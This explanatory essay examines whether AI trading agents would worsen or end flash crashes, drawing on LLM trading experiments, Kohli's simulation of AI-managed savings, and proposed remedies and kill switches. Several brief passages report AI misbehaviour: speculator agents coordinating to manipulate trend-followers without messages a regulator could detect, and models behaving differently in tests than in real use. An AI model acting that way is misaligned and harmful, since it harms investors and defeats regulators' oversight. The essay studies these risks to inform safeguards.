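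Tobias Adrian, who was about to leave a senior post at the International Monetary Fund, gave a similar warning in July 2026. He wrote in an essay that market participants' adoption of AI could cause herding and flash crashes, and he named concentration as a cause, according to *Flash Crash durch KI-Integration* (2026).

These warnings rest mainly on reasoning about how agents would behave. The reasoning is sound but incomplete, because traders who react alike are dangerous only if they react by selling or withdrawing. If many agents all bought at the same moment because prices were low, they would end a crash.

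### The case that agents would buy

In 2010, the E-mini began to recover before fund managers had time to rule out bad news. An AI agent might be able to read every news service, compare prices in related markets and look for an unusually large order in a few seconds.

Faster checking would let a buyer accept a smaller discount. In the earlier example of an index that will either return to 100 or settle at 85, a fund that considered the two equally likely would buy only below 92.5. If an agent's checks raise the chance of a mistake to 80%, it can pay up to

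0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 85 = 97

The fall then ends at 3% instead of 7.5%, provided that enough agents reach this conclusion and have money to spend.

Agents might also differ more than the warnings imply, because their owners will tell them to do different things. A pension fund's agent might have instructions to buy cheap shares and hold them for years, while a market maker's agent has to end each day with no shares. The two could take opposite sides of a trade even if they used the same underlying model.

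In *Can large language models trade?*, Lopez Lira tested how closely large language models, the systems behind chatbots, follow instructions when trading in a simulated stock market. The models placed market and limit orders and took account of prices and dividends, but they stuck to the strategy in their instructions even when it lost money.

This supports the view that different instructions can make AI agents trade differently. An agent told to buy bargains may keep buying when a person would be too afraid to. But an agent told to sell 75,000 contracts by the end of the day may keep selling regardless of price, as Waddell & Reed's program did.

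### Would language models follow the herd?

Two other experiments compared language models with people. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated a classic laboratory study of herding, which here means following earlier traders against one's own information. They used 32 AI traders and averaged the answers of four language models to produce each trader's decisions.

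A simplified version of the experiment shows when herding makes sense. An asset is worth either $100 or nothing, with equal probability. Each trader gets a private hint that is right 70% of the time. The first two traders sell, which suggests that both got bad hints, but the third gets a good one. The good hint cancels one of the bad ones, so the third trader puts the chance of $100 at 30% and values the asset at $30.

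| How the price responds to the two sales | Price | Third trader's valuation | Best decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It reflects both bad hints fully | About $16 | $30 | Buy |
| It hardly responds | About $45 | $30 | Sell, despite the good hint |

In the second case, the market maker who sets the price thinks there is only a 14% chance that the earlier trades carry any information, while the third trader knows that they almost certainly do. It is therefore rational for the third trader to follow the herd, although an observer who saw only the trades might call it panic.

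Hansen and Lee found that the AI traders made more rational decisions than people had. The AI traders relied mostly on their private hints, which suggests that AI advice might lead to fewer bubbles. By explicitly guiding the models to maximise profit, however, the researchers could get them to herd when herding was profitable.

Trading firms would probably give their agents that second kind of instruction. In a flash event the price has already fallen too far, as in the first row, so an agent trying to maximise profit should buy. But it has to know which row applies. On 6 May 2010 there was real bad news from Greece, so an agent could reasonably have believed that prices had not yet fallen far enough.

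The other experiment, *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), found that language models relied more on an asset's fundamental value than people did and did not produce large bubbles as human traders do. Their strategies also varied less than people's. These differences persisted after shocks to dividends and when the models had been through the experiment before.

This is fairly good evidence that language models can judge value calmly, at least when they are given the information they need. The lower variation supports Hall's fear of a brittle market, since traders with similar estimates may all buy or all stay away. Neither experiment tests what happens when different firms' agents have large positions, strict loss limits and only seconds to act.

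### A model of AI-managed savings

Kohli's model, published in October 2026, concerns a slower kind of crash. Companies offer savers AI agents that choose investments, check risks and place trades through a chat. Most of these agents run on a handful of AI models. Kohli asked whether the agents would make market falls worse by selling together, and what could prevent it.

The simulated market contains 20 large US companies, and its price moves are drawn from their real history between 1990 and 2022. Each saver keeps between 30% and 90% of their money in shares. The agents shift some of this money between companies according to their forecasts, and savers consult them more often after large price moves. Half of the agents also sell when volatility rises, and 30% of all agents halve a client's shareholdings after a loss of more than 15%.

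Like portfolio insurance in 1987, such rules can make a fall in prices lead to more selling. For example, a saver has $100,000, including $60,000 in shares, and wants to keep at least $80,000. The cushion above that minimum is $20,000, and the agent holds three times the cushion in shares. After a 10% fall, the shares are worth $54,000 and the saver has $94,000, so the cushion is only $14,000. The agent then sells $12,000 of shares to bring the holding down to $42,000.

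Kohli calculates the combined effect with the same kind of multiplier as the one for forced sales on crypto exchanges:

total fall = first fall / (1 − κ)

Here κ is the further percentage fall that the agents' selling causes for each 1% fall. It rises with the share of the market that agents manage, the fraction of them that follow the selling rule, how much the rule sells and how far each sale moves the price. If κ is 0.2, an initial fall of 1% grows to 1.25%. If four times as much money follows the rule, κ is 0.8 and the same initial fall grows to 5%.

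The full simulation produced no runaway selling. Its price moves grew with roughly the square root of the amount sold, so selling four times as much moved the price only twice as far. Even in a harsher version, where price moves grew in proportion to sales and every agent followed a selling rule, κ reached only 0.06, giving a multiplier of about 1.06. Most of the damage must therefore have come from agents selling together in response to the same volatility or losses.

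Kohli measured that damage by the fall in the index that the agents caused over five days, using the level that only 1% of five-day periods exceeded. This severe fall was 0.62% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.41% when they managed 5%, and 2.16% when they managed 15%. The AI agents' severe falls were 1.47 to 1.90 times as large as those caused by an older type of automated adviser, which had the same forecasts but reviewed each client only once a month. The ratio depended on how much money the agents managed, and its margin of error was wide.

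Kohli also replayed historical crashes with AI agents managing 10% of the market. The last column includes three remedies: spreading trades over several days, varying the settings of the selling rules, and capping the agents' trading on busy days.

| Crash | Fall without agents | Effect of agents | Effect of agents with the three remedies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1998 | 25.3% | 2.5 points deeper | 0.7 points deeper |
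| 2008 | 67.8% | 1.5 points shallower | 1.1 points shallower |
| 2011 | 18.8% | 1.8 points deeper | 0.3 points deeper |
| 2020 | 39.7% | 8.6 points deeper | 2.5 points deeper |
| 2022 | 17.8% | Almost none | Almost none |

The agents made fast crashes deeper by selling as prices fell. In the long decline of 2008, they sold early and began buying again before the low, which slightly reduced the total fall. So agents that never judge whether shares are cheap can still start buying again during a decline, if volatility drops soon enough.

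### Which remedies worked

More AI providers would make the agents' forecasts only somewhat more varied. The model starts from a very concentrated market, in which one provider accounted for 80.5% of AI chatbot use in September 2026. Kohli estimated that the forecasts of all the agents together were only as varied as those of about two independent investors, however many clients the agents served. An unlimited number of equal providers would raise this only to 3.5, because different companies' models also tend to agree with each other.

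But more providers did nothing to reduce severe falls. The table gives the changes when agents managed 5% of the market.

| Remedy | Change in severe falls |
| --- | --- |
| Ten equal AI providers instead of one dominant one | No measurable change |
| Much more personalised forecasts | 6% larger |
| A lot of random noise added to forecasts | 12% larger |
| Spreading each trade over five days | 24% smaller |
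| Capping agents' trading on busy days | 35% smaller |
| Varying the settings of the selling rules | 52% smaller |
| The last three together | 63% smaller |

Forecasts mattered little because they mostly led agents to move money from one company to another. If a million agents expect banks to do badly and drug companies to do well, bank shares fall and drug shares rise, but the index may hardly move. If they instead follow a rule that halves each client's shareholdings, they sell both bank and drug shares. Giving agents different selling rules therefore helped much more than giving them different forecasts.

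The best remedy also depended on the rule the agents followed. Agents that watch volatility all detect the same jump at once, so having them respond at different volatility levels helped most. Agents that sell after a large loss sell a lot at once, so spreading those sales over five days helped more.

Having more providers did help when one of them made a mistake. Kohli gave every agent using one provider the same falsely pessimistic forecast for five days. The index fell by up to 1.05% when that provider served 80% of the agents, 0.67% when it served 40%, and 0.19% when it served 10%. So the number of providers matters if a flash event starts with a false report, like the one about explosions at the White House in 2013.

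The finding that providers otherwise don't matter depends partly on how the model works. Its agents usually have opinions about which shares to own, and leave large cuts in total shareholdings to the risk rules. Real agents could all come to believe that the whole market was about to crash. They would then sell everything for the same reason, even if none had a selling rule, much as in Kohli's test, which gave every agent a false forecast.

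### Speculators that exploit trend-followers

Agents could also make a crash worse on purpose. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes research by Winston Wei Dou and Itay Goldstein on how informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate trend followers, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall.

For example, suppose several speculators know that a share is worth $100. They sell short at an average of $99, pushing the price down to $98. Trend-followers see the fall and sell too, taking the price to $94. The speculators then buy at an average of $96 as the price recovers, and make $3 a share although its value never changed.

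The scheme works only if the speculators wait. Anyone who buys at $98 may stop the fall before the trend-followers have sold much, and the other speculators then lose the chance of a larger profit. Each speculator is therefore tempted to buy early, which helps to end a crash in an ordinary market. AI agents that plan several steps ahead might learn that waiting is more profitable, possibly without exchanging any messages that a regulator could find.

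This is the most direct challenge to the view that buyers who know an asset's value will limit the damage. These buyers know the value, but they return only after helping to push the price down. However, the strategy needs plenty of trend-followers, and it could fail if one well-funded buyer stayed out of it. That buyer could buy all the shares on offer at $98, leaving the speculators with none to buy back cheaply.

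### What simulations cannot show

None of this research reproduces a flash event. Kohli's model advances one trading day at a time, so it can't show bids disappearing and returning within minutes. Its agents also follow fixed rules instead of running on language models. The model represents other investors only through a formula for how trades move prices, so no fund or arbitrage firm can decide to buy when the agents sell. Adding these investors could make the falls much smaller, or larger if they sold first.

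Experiments with language models use real AI systems as traders, but the markets are small and artificial. Hansen and Lee tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, which are much less capable than the systems available in late 2026. Averaging the answers of four models also hides how much they disagreed, which determines whether agents would all sell together.

Researchers also can't predict from an experiment what firms will tell their agents to do. Lopez Lira's traders were very sensitive to their instructions, so a researcher could probably produce a calm market or a rout by changing a few sentences in them. Breeden adds that some AI models behave differently in tests than in real use.

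Central banks are trying to fill some of these gaps. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the Bank rejected a parliamentary committee's complaint that it was waiting to see what AI would do, and said it was running scenarios and simulations. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) announced a simulated market in which language models manage portfolios, with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank as partners. BIS plans to compare these agents with simpler rule-based ones, find out what makes them act alike and test ways of changing their behaviour. Even a very good simulation will leave some doubt until real agents have traded through a crash.

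### Whether buyers and pauses would still work

AI agents could bring buyers back faster, but they don't guarantee that enough buyers will return. An agent that correctly identifies a bargain can buy much of it only if its owner has enough cash and has set a high enough position limit. The Treasury market was short of money in March 2020, and better judgement would not have supplied it.

How an agent acts in a crash would also depend on whom it trades for. An agent trading for a long-term investor with no debt could be the kind of buyer that was missing in 2010. A market maker's agent would probably stop trading when its losses reached a limit, as earlier programs did. If firms mainly use AI to run market making with less capital, the order book could look full on most days but still empty in a crash.

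Trading pauses could become more useful with AI agents, which might check the news and decide on a bid within five seconds. The reopening auction would then attract buyers who previously would have needed a much longer pause. This depends on the agents finding reliable information, since a pause would not help them if every source repeated the same false report.

Faster agents could also exploit the weaknesses of pauses. They can calculate how close the market is to a public trigger and sell before the market reaches it, which would strengthen the magnet effect. During a pause, they can move to any related market that is still open. Pauses coordinated across markets and triggers that traders can't easily predict would therefore matter more than they do now.

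A pause is little use against the slow selling in Kohli's model, because a fall of 1.41% over five days is far below the 7% trigger for US shares. Kohli's cap on trading suits this problem better because it slows the agents without closing the market. In the version in the table, the cap starts when the agents' combined trading reaches 20% of normal daily volume, and limits it to 10%. The cap restricted trading on about 15% of days when used alone, but on only 0.7% when the other two remedies were also in place.

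The cap needs information that no single company has, because each one sees only its own clients' trades. Kohli proposes that companies submit encrypted totals with a little random noise added, so that a regulator learns the sum but not what any client did. With ten million clients, the cap worked as well on these noisy totals as on exact ones. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the noise triggered the cap on many ordinary days.

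### Whether stops and cancellations would still work

A firm's own means of halting its trading matters more when an agent can do things its owner did not expect. At Knight Capital, a limit failed to stop the trading because it wasn't connected to the program placing the orders. An AI agent's limits should be connected to its trading but kept in separate software that the agent can't change, because tests may not reveal how it will behave. Simple limits on order size, losses and price would catch a malfunctioning agent and a typing error equally well.

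Popowicz (2026) reports in *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* that Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, called in September for an AI kill switch that would reach beyond one firm. Breeden has raised the possibility of market-wide guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

A switch that stops every agent would also stop those that were buying. In the earlier example of ten market makers, the price fell to $92 when all ten kept buying and to $80 when only two did. If eight of the ten used agents from one AI provider, switching off that provider's model would leave two buyers, and the price would fall to $80. A switch that blocked an agent's new sell orders but left its bids in place would do less harm, though a market maker can't keep bidding for long if it can't sell what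 it buys.

A kill switch therefore suits a fault like Knight's, where nobody needs the orders, but is risky in a general panic. Regulators would have to tell the two apart within seconds. It would be safer to stop faulty agents one at a time and, if that failed, pause the whole market together.

Trade cancellations would change least if AI agents did the trading. An exchange can void a trade at one cent whether a person or an AI agent sent the order, and price bands now block most such trades. Agents may even handle the published cancellation thresholds better than people do, because they can calculate exactly which purchases are safe. But a cancellation would hurt an agent more than most traders if it hedges each purchase with dozens of trades in other markets.

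Exchanges can't undo most of the harm the warnings describe. In Kohli's model and in the example with the trend-followers, investors sell at prices a few percent too low, well within the range exchanges allow. An investor whose agent sold badly would have to seek compensation from the company that provided it. According to Business Quarter, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee says questions of accountability, liability and compensation remain unresolved. Firms will first have to establish which agent placed an order, whom it was acting for and what it was allowed to do.
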